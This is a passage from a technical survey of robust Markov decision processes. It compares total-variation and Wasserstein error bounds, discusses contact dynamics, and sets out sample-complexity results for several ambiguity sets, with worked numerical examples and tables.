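*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) derives the constant by following value iteration, which can start from v = 0 with a Lipschitz constant of 0. Suppose the current v has constant K. Moving the state by x changes an action's reward by at most Cx and its average next value by at most KLx. The action's total value therefore has a constant of at most C + γLK, and so does the maximum over actions. Repeated sweeps give

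C [1 + γL + (γL)² + …] = C / (1−γL),

provided γL is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and C = 1, the constant is 1.8 for L = 0.5, 10 for L = 1 and 100 for L = 1.1. Longer horizons leave less room: L must be below 1.11 at γ = 0.9 and below 1.0101 at γ = 0.99.

This argument covers the optimal value function. A fixed policy may choose different actions in neighbouring states, so its value can jump even when C and L are small. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) want a simulator that predicts the value of every policy in a class. Their Wasserstein guarantee therefore needs the much stronger assumption that a single Lipschitz constant holds for all those policies' values.

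### Three cases at γ = 0.9

Let the states be positions from 0 to 1, with C = 1. The total-variation column below uses the largest possible span, 10, so the bound is 9 × 10 × δ. With L = 1, the Lipschitz constant is also 10, so the Wasserstein bound is 9 × 10 × w.

| Model error | L | δ | w | Total-variation bound | Wasserstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every landing is off by 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.9 |
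| 1% chance of a jump of length 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1% chance of a jump of length 1 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 | none |

These are limits on the error in the predicted value. The limits on the loss from using the wrong policy are twice as large.

In the first case both models are deterministic, so the total-variation error is 1, as it was for the heavier cart. The resulting bound of 90 is vacuous because no transition error can change a value by more than 9. The first reward is the same in both models, and all later rewards are worth at most 9 in total. The Wasserstein bound is informative, and a simple example comes very close to it. Suppose a robot's reward equals its position. In the nominal model the robot stays where it is, but the real robot drifts by 0.01 per step until it reaches the end. Starting from 0, the nominal value is 0 and the true value is almost exactly 0.9.

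The two bounds are equal in the second case only because the jump crosses the whole state space. A 1% chance of a jump of length 0.2 would reduce the Wasserstein bound to 0.18 and leave the general total-variation bound at 0.9. In a space ten times as long with the same C and L, a 1% chance of a jump across the whole space would raise the Wasserstein bound to 9 and still leave the total-variation bound at 0.9. The Wasserstein calculation applies the full slope of 10 over the whole distance, although no two values can differ by more than 10.

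In the third case, γL is 1.08, so the series for the Lipschitz constant diverges. The total-variation bound still holds because it doesn't involve L, but it is of little use if the error is a shift, since it is then still 90.

### Why the total-variation bound can exceed every possible loss

The usual total-variation bound, γδ/(1−γ)², is known as the simulation lemma. It becomes vacuous once δ reaches 1−γ, which is only 1% at γ = 0.99. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the standard proof, which adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step. With δ = 0.01, the proof counts 150% of the probability as misplaced after 150 steps.

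Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two models' state distributions still have in common. At least a share 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so after 150 steps at most 78% of the probability has gone astray. For any fixed policy, this gives a largest possible value error of

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

In the shift case this is 9, the largest loss any transition error can cause, and in the jump case it is 0.83. At γ = 0.99 with δ = 0.01, it is about 50, compared with 99 from the simulation lemma.

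A two-state example proves that no smaller bound is possible. The first state gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. In one model, each state always leads back to itself. The other model is the same except that the first state moves to the second with probability δ. The value of the first state is 1/(1−γ) without this transition and 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) with it.

The second of these values is also the limit, given earlier, on the span of a robust value under total variation. Substituting that span into the general bound with ρ = δ gives exactly Lobel and Parr's formula, so the accumulated error stays within the possible range.

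### When nearby states drift apart

The missing Wasserstein bound at L = 1.2 reflects a real change in the value function. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives an example in which each step multiplies the state by a constant and caps it at 1. If the constant is 1.2 and the reward equals the state, a system that starts at 0 stays there and earns nothing, while one that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 after 26 steps and has a value of 1.45. With L = 1, their values could differ by at most 0.1.

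If the real system also gets a push of 0.01 at every step, which the nominal model leaves out, the true value from state 0 is about 2.9 instead of the predicted 0. The same push changed the value by only 0.9 in the drifting-robot example, where L was 1.

When γL is above 1, the value function still has a weaker form of smoothness called Hölder continuity. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, let the distance between two trajectories grow by a factor of L per step until it reaches the width of the state space. They show that the gap in value is at most a constant times the starting distance raised to the power ln(1/γ)/ln L. For L = 1.2, the power is 0.58 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.055 at γ = 0.99, where the bound allows a large gap even for a tiny starting distance.

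Harder and Peitz prove this for a fixed policy, but the same step-by-step argument covers the optimal value. For the 0.01 shift at L = 1.2, the one-step error can be as large as 1.45, which gives a bound of 9 × 1.45 = 13 on the total error. That bound is still vacuous. A shift of 0.001 lowers it to 3.6, so the designer needs a much more accurate model to get any guarantee.

How often this happens depends on the task and the time step. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) states that the long-run rate at which trajectories separate is typically positive in many continuous-control environments. The Lipschitz condition can still hold if discounting outweighs this growth, but at γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough to break it.

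Random noise helps because it makes the next-state distributions of neighbouring states overlap. Harder and Peitz show that adding normal noise at every step makes a fixed policy's value function differentiable, even in a system where it is nowhere differentiable without the noise. The function can still be steep, however. With γ = 0.9 and C = 1, their formula limits the slope to about 37 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and to about 360 when the standard deviation is 0.01. For a shift of 0.01, the value error is therefore bounded by 3.3 and 32 respectively, so the guarantee is useful only for the noisier system.

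*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a similar argument to show that the value is Lipschitz when transitions change gradually in total variation. The argument needs no limit on γL, but it does require nearby states to offer similar actions. This condition fails if, for example, a robot can press a lift button only when the button is within reach.

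### Contact and collision

The Lipschitz condition fails more abruptly for robots that touch things. Suppose blocks fall at 2 metres per second and stop immediately on landing. If one block lands just before the end of a 10-millisecond step and another, starting a millimetre higher, lands just after it, their velocities at the end of the step differ by 2 metres per second. The difference stays the same however close the two starting heights are, provided one block lands before the step ends and the other after, so no finite L is large enough, and rescaling the ground distance doesn't remove the jump.

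*Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) shows a related effect with a block that lands on one corner. A tiny difference in the block's starting position determines which way it tips, so two trajectories that start almost identically end in very different states.

Simulators often hide the difficulty by softening contact. Parmar and colleagues tested three contact settings in the MuJoCo simulator. Even in the hardest, which was close to the default, a 10-centimetre cube sank about 12 millimetres into the ground on impact. Real objects often deform too little to see, so a Lipschitz constant measured in such a simulator can be far too low for the real robot.

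The bound that uses v̂ still holds here, because it needs only the nominal value to be smooth. But w must cover the worst mismatch between the soft simulator and the hard floor, which can be large near an impact. Learned models can have the same problem. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, note that common methods assume continuous motion and so predict impacts and sticking due to friction unrealistically. They instead learn smooth descriptions of the objects' geometry, and the motion predicted from these can still jump.

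Total variation doesn't require the smoothness assumption, but it helps little with contact, because δ is close to 1 if both models are nearly deterministic and disagree slightly about when the block lands.

### Stable values and stable actions

The smoothness of the robust value comes from the rewards and the dynamics, so it is doubtful that Wasserstein sets lead to smooth values and, through them, to smooth behaviour. If the radius is the same for every state and action, the steepness of the robust value has the same limit, C/(1−γL), under an order-1 Wasserstein set as under a total-variation set. This is because the adversary in both dual formulas replaces v with a function that is no steeper than v.

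Contamination can even do better, because it replaces γ with γ(1−ρ). At γ = 0.9, L = 1.2 and ρ = 0.1, the growth factor falls from 1.08 to 0.97, and the robust value has a Lipschitz constant of at most 36. The same holds for total variation when the nominal model is deterministic.

The second step fails because taking a maximum over actions keeps the values Lipschitz but doesn't limit how abruptly the maximising action changes. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at each end, and its reward falls steadily with the distance to the nearest charger. The best action is to move towards the nearer charger, so it switches from left to right at the middle of the corridor. Two starting points just either side of the middle have almost the same value, but the robot ends up at opposite ends of the corridor.

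A small model error can flip an action in the same way. If the nominal model slightly overstates how far the robot moves to the left, the switching point moves a little, and a robot that starts between the old and new switching points goes to the other charger. The bound on policy loss still applies, so the change of direction loses little value. Zhou and colleagues see it as an advantage that their analysis allows discontinuous policies, because they then have to assume continuity only for the model. A designer who wants gradual actions, perhaps to reduce wear on a motor, has to add that requirement separately.

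Dann and colleagues warn that two models can have the same optimal value even when no policy is near-optimal in both. For instance, in the three-state example from the start, a designer who plans for p = 0.6 when p is actually 0.4 predicts the optimal value of 2.84 exactly, but the resulting policy falls 0.95 short of it.

### Why a bound is not the loss

In that example the general bound on policy loss is 3.6, because δ is 0.2 and v̂ has a span of 1. The actual loss is about a quarter of this. The bound is loose partly because it uses the largest one-step error at every step, although the model is wrong only about moves from the start state, which the process visits every other step.

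Dann and colleagues reduce this kind of slack by weighting each error by how often a policy visits the state and action where it occurs. If a simulator is wrong only about a rare collision, and a policy spends 1% of its discounted time in such states, the bound on that policy's value error falls to 1% of the uniform bound. A planner that trains in the simulator may undo this gain by finding a policy that keeps returning to the states where the simulator overestimates value. To find the policies most at risk, Dann and colleagues solve a second reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's one-step Wasserstein error.

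Sometimes a model error does no harm. In the drifting-robot example, the Wasserstein bound on policy loss is 1.8, but the actual loss is 0 if the robot has no choice of action. Bozkurt and colleagues give a more important case from linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. If the nominal model leaves out zero-mean noise, its optimal policy is still optimal in the real system, even though the Wasserstein error equals the average size of the noise and, with continuous noise, the total-variation error is 1. Zhou and colleagues note earlier work which found that when the linear dynamics are slightly wrong, the loss shrinks with the square of the model error. Halving the error then cuts the loss by three quarters but only halves the general bound.

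The bounds also don't establish that a robust policy is better than the nominal one, because both get the same bound. Suppose the true model lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, and let e = γ/(1−γ) × (Lipschitz constant of v̂) × ρ. The nominal policy loses at most 2e. The robust policy's true value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the nominal policy's worst-case value, which is at least v̂ − e. The true optimum is at most v̂ + e, so the robust policy also loses at most 2e. The same argument works for total variation, with the span in place of the Lipschitz constant.

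### Average reward per step

Some systems run indefinitely, and their designers care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. Letting γ approach 1 turns the condition that γL is below 1 into the stricter condition that L itself is below 1. Suppose that both models meet this condition with the same constants and that the state space is compact. Zhou and colleagues show that the best average rewards then differ by at most

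C w / (1−L),

and that using the wrong model's policy costs at most twice this amount per step. With C = 1, L = 0.5 and w = 0.01, these limits are 0.02 and 0.04.

At L = 1 the guarantee can fail completely. The drifting robot eventually reaches position 1 and stays there, so its average reward is 1, while the nominal model predicts 0 for a robot that starts at 0. With discounting, the difference was only 0.9 out of a possible 9, because most of the drift happened late, when rewards had little weight.

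Total variation also needs an extra condition here. In Lobel and Parr's two-state example, any positive probability of moving to the state without reward eventually takes the system there, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0. One sufficient condition is that the next-state distribution for every state and action contains the same fixed distribution with weight at least m. The effect of the starting state then fades over time. Zhou and colleagues use this condition to show that one starting state's long-run advantage over another is at most 1/m. A total-variation error of δ therefore changes the best average reward by at most δ/m, which is 0.05 per step when δ = 0.01 and m = 0.2.

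## How many samples each distance needs with a simulator

The bounds on lost value take the error of the nominal model as given. When the nominal model comes from a simulator, part of that error is sampling error, which the designer can reduce by drawing more samples. The number needed depends on the ambiguity set. For total variation in discounted problems, theorists have determined this number up to constants and logarithmic factors. For Wasserstein sets, the published bound is almost certainly too high.

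### The plug-in method and the first bounds

Nearly all the bounds concern the standard method described earlier, called the plug-in method because it treats observed frequencies as the simulator's true probabilities. It draws N simulated next states for each state-action pair, or N × SA samples in total. The policy must come within ε of the best robust value for the ball around the simulator's true probabilities, not the estimated ones.

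Sampling error is harder to control here than for an ordinary average. The worst-case average isn't linear in the estimated probabilities, so the plug-in estimate of it is biased. The value function also comes from the same samples as the probabilities it multiplies, whereas the usual error formulas assume a function chosen before the data arrive. Panaganti and Kalathil dealt with the second problem by requiring accurate averages for every value function on a fine grid. The number of functions on such a grid grows exponentially with S, and its logarithm multiplies N, so their bound for total variation has an extra factor of S:

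S²A / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²).

They left open whether this factor, or the extra factor of 1/(1−γ), is unavoidable. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021), from about the same time, also gave lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs. Its lower bound equals the ordinary one for ρ up to 1−γ but falls quickly for larger ρ, which left a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

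The table gives the results for S = 100, A = 10, γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Result for total variation | Type | Formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* | upper | S²A / (ρ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹⁵ |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | upper | S²A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹³ |
| *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* | upper | SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹¹ |
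| Shi and colleagues | upper and lower | SA / ((1−γ)²ρε²) | 10⁸ |
| *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* | lower | SA(1−γ) / (ρ⁴ε²) | 10⁵ |

An ordinary problem of the same size needs 10⁹.

### Total variation from both sides

Let N₀ = SA/((1−γ)³ε²) be the ordinary count. Shi and colleagues proved that the total-variation count is about

SA / ((1−γ)² ε²) × min{1/(1−γ), 1/ρ}.

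It equals N₀ for radii up to 1−γ. Beyond that, 1/ρ replaces one of the three horizon factors.

The proof of the upper bound starts from the fact that the learned policy is the best one in the estimated problem. Its loss in the true problem is therefore at most the sum of two estimation errors, one in the robust value of the truly best policy and one in the robust value of the learned policy. Each error accumulates from errors in the worst-case average at single steps.

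In the dual formula, the term subtracted for each cap η doesn't depend on the samples, so the one-step error is at most the largest error, over all caps, in the sample average of the capped values. With N samples, that error is roughly the standard deviation of the next value divided by √N.

A crude calculation would then add up 1/(1−γ) steps, each with an error of span/√N. But the next value can't be that spread out at every step. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere in the range whatever the current state, all states would have the same future, and their values could differ only by one step's reward. The variance per step therefore averages about the span, not its square, and the total error is about

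√span / ((1−γ) √N).

Under total variation, the span is at most about 1/ρ because the adversary can send the system to the worst state from anywhere. In the example, this gives an error of 316/√N, so an error of 1 requires N = 100,000 samples for each of the 1,000 state-action pairs. Shi and colleagues avoid the extra factor of S by comparing the estimated problem with auxiliary problems that each leave out one state's samples.

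The proof of the lower bound uses two problems that are hard to tell apart but have different best actions. Each has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. Under the nominal model, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action is slightly more likely than the other to reach the good state, and the two problems differ only in which action that is.

Suppose the chances are 0.106 under the better action and 0.105 under the worse one. The adversary subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving about 0.006 and 0.005, and also sends the system from the good state back to the bad one with probability 0.1. The robust value of the bad state is then about 5.2 under the better action and 4.3 under the worse one. Telling the original chances apart takes on the order of 100,000 trials, because the variance of a single trial is about 0.1 and the squared difference between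 the chances is one in a million. This matches the N in the upper bound. The lower bound in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* was weaker because it used the same hard example at every radius, while Shi and colleagues adjust the example's probabilities to ρ.

The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way, but their constants in the proofs are about 2 million and about 1/100,000 respectively, so neither predicts how many samples a real project needs. At γ = 0.99, the lower bound applies only for ε up to about 0.05. At ε = 0.04, which both theorems cover, every count in the example is 625 times larger, and the ratio between ordinary and robust learning is still 10.

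The factor SA in the lower bound depends on sampling every state-action pair equally often. Only the bad state is hard to learn about in these two problems, so a learner that knew this could take all its samples there.

Shi and colleagues extend the result to recorded data. If every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction m of the records, 1/m replaces SA. In the example, if the rarest pair appears once per 100,000 records, the required number of samples rises from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰.

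### Whether robustness makes learning easier

Shi and colleagues conclude that a robust policy under total variation is never harder to learn than an ordinary one. In the example, the robust policy takes 10⁸ samples to learn, compared with 10⁹ for the ordinary one. The contamination model helps explain the saving, because planning under it is ordinary planning with a lower discount factor, γ′ = γ(1−ρ), which shortens the horizon in the example from 100 steps to 9.2.

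A shorter horizon makes learning much cheaper, but part of the saving is lost again. If a policy loses ε′ in the short-horizon problem, its robust value can fall by up to ε′(1−γ′)/(1−γ), because the value of the worst state affects every other state over the full horizon. The learner therefore has to aim for ε′ = ε(1−γ)/(1−γ′). Putting γ′ and ε′ into the ordinary formula gives

SA / ((1−γ′)³ ε′²) = SA / ((1−γ)² (1−γ′) ε²),

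or 9.2 × 10⁷ samples. Since 1−γ′ always lies between the larger of 1−γ and ρ and twice that amount, this is the total-variation rate again. The robust problem is easier to learn largely because it looks less far ahead.

The comparison also depends on how one measures accuracy. An error of 1 is 1% of the largest possible span in the ordinary problem, which is 100, but 10% of the largest span under total variation, which is about 10. Suppose instead that the learner wants an error of at most a share α of the span. Substituting ε = α/(1−γ) in the ordinary formula and ε = α/ρ in the robust one gives

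ordinary: SA / ((1−γ) α²),

total variation: SA ρ / ((1−γ)² α²).

| Accuracy target | Ordinary | Total variation, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 in both problems | 10⁹ | 10⁸ |
| ε = 10% of the largest span | 10⁷ | 10⁸ |

The ranking now reverses, with total variation needing ρ/(1−γ) = 10 times as many samples, and the ratio grows with the radius. This ratio comes from dividing one formula by the other, not from a separate theorem, and it assumes the largest possible spans, which a particular problem may not reach.

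The first row suits someone who loses a fixed amount of money per unit of reward. The second row suits problems in which actions matter mainly through the states they lead to, because the span then limits how much a single choice can matter, though not how much two policies can differ. For example, if one action gives a reward of 1 in every state and another gives 0, always choosing the first is worth 100 more than always choosing the second, at any radius.

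A low sample count can also mean that the robust policy makes little use of the data. At ρ = 1, finding the policy requires no transition samples, though the formula still gives 10⁷. The lower bound doesn't contradict this, because it holds only for radii some fixed distance below 1.

### The Wasserstein bound and its extra factor

Xu and colleagues published the first sample bound for Wasserstein sets. They study problems with H steps, draw a fresh batch of samples for each step and plan backwards from the last step. The next step's value function therefore comes from different samples than the current step's transition probabilities. This lets them replace the grid of value functions with a grid over the single dual variable, which removes the factor of S.

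For total variation they obtain SAH⁵/ε². This is a factor of H above the ordinary SAH⁴/ε², because their proof uses the range of the values and ignores their variance. For Wasserstein distance of order p, the bound is

SAH⁵/ε² × (B + ρ^p)² / ρ^(2p),

where B is the largest ground distance raised to the power p. In this formula ρ is the radius after taking the p-th root, so the transport budget is ρ^p. At order 1 the two are the same.

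On a 10-metre track, the last factor is about 10,000 with an order-1 radius of 10 centimetres and about a million with a radius of 1 centimetre. It goes to infinity as the radius shrinks to zero, even though a radius of zero gives the ordinary problem, which needs only SAH⁴/ε² samples.

When the distance between any two different states is 1, the order-1 Wasserstein ball is exactly the total-variation ball. Yet at ρ = 0.1, the Wasserstein theorem requires (1.1/0.1)² = 121 times as many samples as the total-variation theorem in the same paper, which is further evidence that the factor is unnecessary.

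The factor comes from one step in the proof. Under the Wasserstein dual, the learner has to estimate the average of

min over y of [v(y) + λ d(x,y)^p],

where λ is the price of transport. Xu and colleagues bound this function by H + λB, as if the adversary might have to pay for the longest possible move. Since λ can be as large as H/ρ^p, the bound can reach H(B + ρ^p)/ρ^p, and squaring it produces the factor. But the adversary can always leave the probability at x, which costs nothing, so the function never exceeds v(x). It stays between 0 and H at every price. Xu and colleagues use this fact themselves when they derive the range of λ.

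With H in place of H + λB, the rest of their proof gives SAH⁵/ε², the same as for total variation. The radius then appears only in the logarithm, through the number of grid points for λ. On a finite state space, even that dependence disappears. If d is the smallest distance between two distinct states, then once λ exceeds H/dᵖ, the penalty for moving probability to another state is larger than any reduction in value the move could produce, so the grid can stop there for any radius. This correction follows from their proof but is not a published theorem.

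In the same paper, Xu and colleagues tested the method on a gambling problem with 51 possible balances and 50 bets. The loss shrank roughly as 1/√N for all four ambiguity sets. With 100 samples per pair, it also fell as the radius ρ grew from 0.1 to 0.4, which they take to support the bounds' dependence on ρ. But they divided each curve by its own maximum, so the test can't confirm the size of the factor that depends on ρ. They also didn't test radii near zero, where that factor grows without limit. They report a 1/ρ pattern for total variation too, although their total-variation theorem contains no such factor.

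They prove no lower bound for Wasserstein sets. In discounted problems, the total-variation lower bound applies when all ground distances equal 1, so an upper bound that holds for every ground distance cannot be smaller. A matching result for general distances seems to be missing.

The span of the robust value suggests how many samples Wasserstein sets might need. If c is the largest ground distance, an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains a total-variation ball of radius ρ/c. The adversary can therefore send the system from any state to the worst one with probability ρ/c, so the span of the discounted robust value is at most 1/(1−γ(1−ρ/c)). For the 10-metre track with a radius of 10 centimetres and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 50, compared with 100 for ordinary values. If the variance argument of Shi and colleagues also held for Wasserstein sets, the count would be about the smaller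 of N₀ and N₀(1−γ)c/ρ. On the track, both are 10⁹, so robust learning would need about as many samples as ordinary learning. This is a conjecture, since their proof covers only total variation.

### Chi-square, Kullback–Leibler and norm sets

Learning a robust policy with a chi-square set can take many more samples than learning an ordinary policy. At ρ = 1, Shi and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, which is 100 times N₀ when γ = 0.99.

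The chi-square adversary magnifies errors in the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a disaster has a nominal probability of 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1. The adversary can raise this probability to at most 0.0033. If the learner estimates the nominal probability as 0.0002, the limit becomes 0.0047, so an error of 0.0001 changes the worst case by 0.0014. Under total variation with the same radius, the same error moves the limit only from 0.1001 to 0.1002. A rare event normally adds little to sampling error because its estimated probability varies little from sample to sample, but this no longer holds under the chi-square adversary.

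For other chi-square radii, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* credits Shi and colleagues with an upper bound of N₀ × (1 + max{ρ, √ρ}/(1−γ)) and a lower bound of N₀ × (1 + ρ/(1−γ)), which match over part of the range. At ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bounds are 33 and 11 times N₀. These figures can't be compared directly with those for a total-variation radius of 0.1, which describes a different set, but under total variation no radius raises the count above N₀.

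Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets have taken longer to understand. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound for them contains an exponential in the horizon, which at γ = 0.99 is at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Later bounds replaced it with a dependence on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The KL paper, from November 2026, proves an upper bound for ρ below 1 of

N₀ × (1 + min{e^(ρ/p_min), √ρ/p_min, 1/p_min} + √ρ/(1−γ)).

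With p_min = 0.001 and the other numbers as before, the new upper bound is 3.5 × 10¹¹ samples, compared with 10¹⁴ from the best earlier bound. The new lower bound is 1.1 × 10¹⁰, so a gap of a factor of about 30 remains. When ρ is below both (1−γ)² and p_min, the upper bound is of the same order as N₀.

At very large radii, learning under KL again takes fewer samples. Putting all the probability on a next state with nominal probability q gives a KL divergence of ln(1/q). Once ρ reaches ln(1/p_min), or 6.9 in the example, the adversary can therefore choose any next state that is possible under the nominal model. The learner then only needs to find out which next states are possible. Observing each of them once takes about SA/p_min samples, or a million here. This count does not depend on ε or the horizon, because a complete list of possible next states gives the exact answer.

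For sets based on Lp norms, the sample bounds are similar to those for total variation. Clavier and colleagues prove the same upper and lower bounds, up to constants, for a wide class of smooth norms with (s,a)-rectangular sets. As with total variation, the adversary can move a fixed amount of probability to the worst state from any state, which keeps the span small. Under the L2 norm, for example, moving probability m from one state to another is a change of size m√2, so a radius of 0.1 allows a move of about 0.07. The norm also doesn't divide by the nominal probability, which would magnify errors in rare events.

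Clavier and colleagues also find that s-rectangular norm sets need no more samples than (s,a)-rectangular ones, once the radius accounts for the number of actions. Earlier s-rectangular bounds were larger. Their matching lower bound for the s-rectangular case covers only the L∞ norm.

### Average reward per step

Without discounting, the total reward over an endless run is usually infinite, so theorists compare starting states by their bias. A state's bias is the extra reward that starting there brings over the whole run, compared with earning the long-run average at every step. The span of the bias replaces the horizon 1/(1−γ). Ordinary learning needs about SAh₀/ε² samples, where h₀ is the bias span of the nominal problem and ε is now a loss per step.

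Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, found the corresponding rate for total variation in August 2026. Let h_ρ be the bias span of the robust problem. The count is

- SA/ε² × min{h₀, h_ρ}, if ε is larger than about ρh₀;
- SA/ε² × (min{h₀, h_ρ} + ρh_ρ²), if ε is smaller.

They prove matching lower bounds, again up to constants and logarithms. Earlier upper bounds grew with the square of a span at least as large as h_ρ.

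The adversary can lower the best nominal average reward by at most the threshold ρh₀, because the shift at each step causes a loss of at most ρ times the span h₀. With h₀ = 20 and ρ = 0.001, the threshold is 0.02 per step. A designer who accepts a loss of 0.05 can then ignore the ambiguity set, because the nominal model's optimal policy already has a good enough robust value.

When the designer needs more accuracy than that, robust learning can need more samples than ordinary learning. For example, if ρ = 0.1, ε = 0.01, h₀ = 2 and h_ρ = 10, the ordinary count is proportional to 2 and the robust count to 2 + 0.1 × 10² = 12, which is six times as large. Yang and colleagues show that any combination of the two spans can occur when some state-action pairs are allowed smaller radii. Shi and colleagues compare the hardest ordinary problem with the hardest robust one, so their result doesn't guarantee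 that adding an ambiguity set makes a given problem easier to learn.

*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, limits the spans themselves. For a ball with the same radius at every state-action pair, some solution of the robust Bellman equation has a bias span of at most

- 1/ρ under total variation,
- (c/ρ)^p under Wasserstein distance of order p,

where c is the largest ground distance and ρ is again the radius after the p-th root. Two-state examples reach both limits. The reason is the same as for discounted values, except that under Wasserstein distance the adversary can reach the worst state with probability (ρ/c)^p per step instead of ρ. On the 10-metre track with a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is 100 at order 1 and 10,000 at order 2. Under total variation with ρ = 0.1 it is 10.

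For total variation, the two papers together imply that if h_ρ is at most 1/ρ, the count is at most about 2SA/(ρε²), since ρh_ρ² is then at most h_ρ. This agrees with the discounted result, because a discounted loss of ε corresponds to about (1−γ)ε per step. In the running example, a loss of 1 at γ = 0.99 is 0.01 per step, and SA/(ρ × 0.01²) is again 10⁸.

For Wasserstein sets, the September paper proves an upper bound of

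SA × span² / (p_min² ε²)

for learning a policy, and the same bound covers total variation, KL and a family of divergences that includes chi-square. With p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.01 per step, it gives 10¹³ samples for total variation at ρ = 0.1, or 100,000 times the count of Yang and colleagues, and 10¹⁵ for the order-1 Wasserstein set on the track. The dependence on p_min is probably slack for Wasserstein sets too, since the total-variation rate doesn't contain it and total variation is the special case with all distances equal to 1.

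The September result has the advantage of assuming much less. Yang and colleagues require every policy, under every model in the set, to have exactly one group of states that the system keeps revisiting. For total-variation and Wasserstein balls, the September paper requires only a positive radius, because the adversary can then connect any two states. Its span limit goes to infinity as the radius shrinks, which can happen because the problem itself gets harder. For example, if two rooms have no door between them and different average rewards, the gap in total reward between starting in one and starting in the other keeps growing over time.

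Its main experiment provides little evidence about Wasserstein distance, because the Wasserstein set it used was also a total-variation set. The set used order 2 and a distance of 1 between any two different states, so its radius of 0.1 was equivalent to a total-variation radius of 0.01. For all four kinds of set, the error in the estimated average reward shrank at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per state-action pair.

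*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers Wasserstein sets, by enclosing each Wasserstein ball in a total-variation ball. The proof requires a radius below half the smallest distance between two states, and often far below it. On a grid with 1-centimetre cells, the radius must be under half a centimetre, so the set excludes a model in which the robot overshoots by one cell on every step. This is the smallest every-step error that the grid can represent, and covering small errors of this kind is the main reason to choose Wasserstein distance.

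### The bounds side by side

All entries omit constants and logarithms. The two Wasserstein rows use the radius after the p-th root, and the sets are (s,a)-rectangular.

| Setting | Distance | Upper bound | Lower bound | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | none | N₀ = SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | N₀ | finite states and actions |
| Discounted | total variation | N₀ × min{1, (1−γ)/ρ} | same | small ε; lower bound needs ρ below 1 by a fixed margin |
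| Discounted | Lp norms | N₀ × min{1, (1−γ)/ρ} | same | smooth norm; radius below a maximum |
| Discounted | chi-square | N₀ × (1 + max{ρ, √ρ}/(1−γ)) | N₀ × (1 + ρ/(1−γ)) | bounds match over part of the range |
| Discounted | KL, ρ < 1 | N₀ × (1 + min{e^(ρ/p_min), √ρ/p_min, 1/p_min} + √ρ/(1−γ)) | N₀ × max{1, ρe^ρ/(1−γ), ρ²(1−γ)/p_min} | lower bound for ρ from 1−γ to ln(1/p_min) |
| Discounted | KL, ρ ≥ ln(1/p_min) | SA/p_min | SA/p_min | adversary can pick any possible next state |
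| H steps | none | SAH⁴/ε² | SAH⁴/ε² | transitions may change from step to step |
| H steps | total variation | SAH⁵/ε² | none proved with it | fresh samples for each step |
| H steps | Wasserstein, order p | SAH⁵(B+ρ^p)²/(ρ^(2p)ε²); SAH⁵/ε² after the correction | none known | fresh samples for each step |
| Average reward | total variation | SA/ε² × min{h₀, h_ρ}, plus SAρh_ρ²/ε² if ε is below about ρh₀ | same | one recurrent group of states for every policy and model |
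| Average reward | Wasserstein, order p | SA(c/ρ)^(2p)/(p_min²ε²) | none known | positive radius no larger than c |

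## Continuous states and radii set from data

The sample counts so far assume a radius that stays fixed however many samples the simulator returns. When the data come from the real system, the designer may instead want a radius just large enough for the ball to contain the true model with, say, 95% confidence. That radius should shrink as data accumulate. Ramani (2026) warns in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* that the two problems look alike but have different targets, so their results aren't comparable. With continuous states, total variation and Wasserstein distance do about equally well when the radius is fixed, but very differently when it is set from data.

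In a continuous state space, the system almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the designer can't collect repeated samples for each state-action pair. Much of the theory therefore assumes that the next state is f(s,a,w), where f is a known function and w is an m-dimensional random disturbance, such as wind or customer demand, with the same unknown distribution at every step. Each observed disturbance can then be used to estimate transitions from every state-action pair. The ambiguity set is a ball around the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observed disturbances probability 1/N.

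### Learning with a fixed radius

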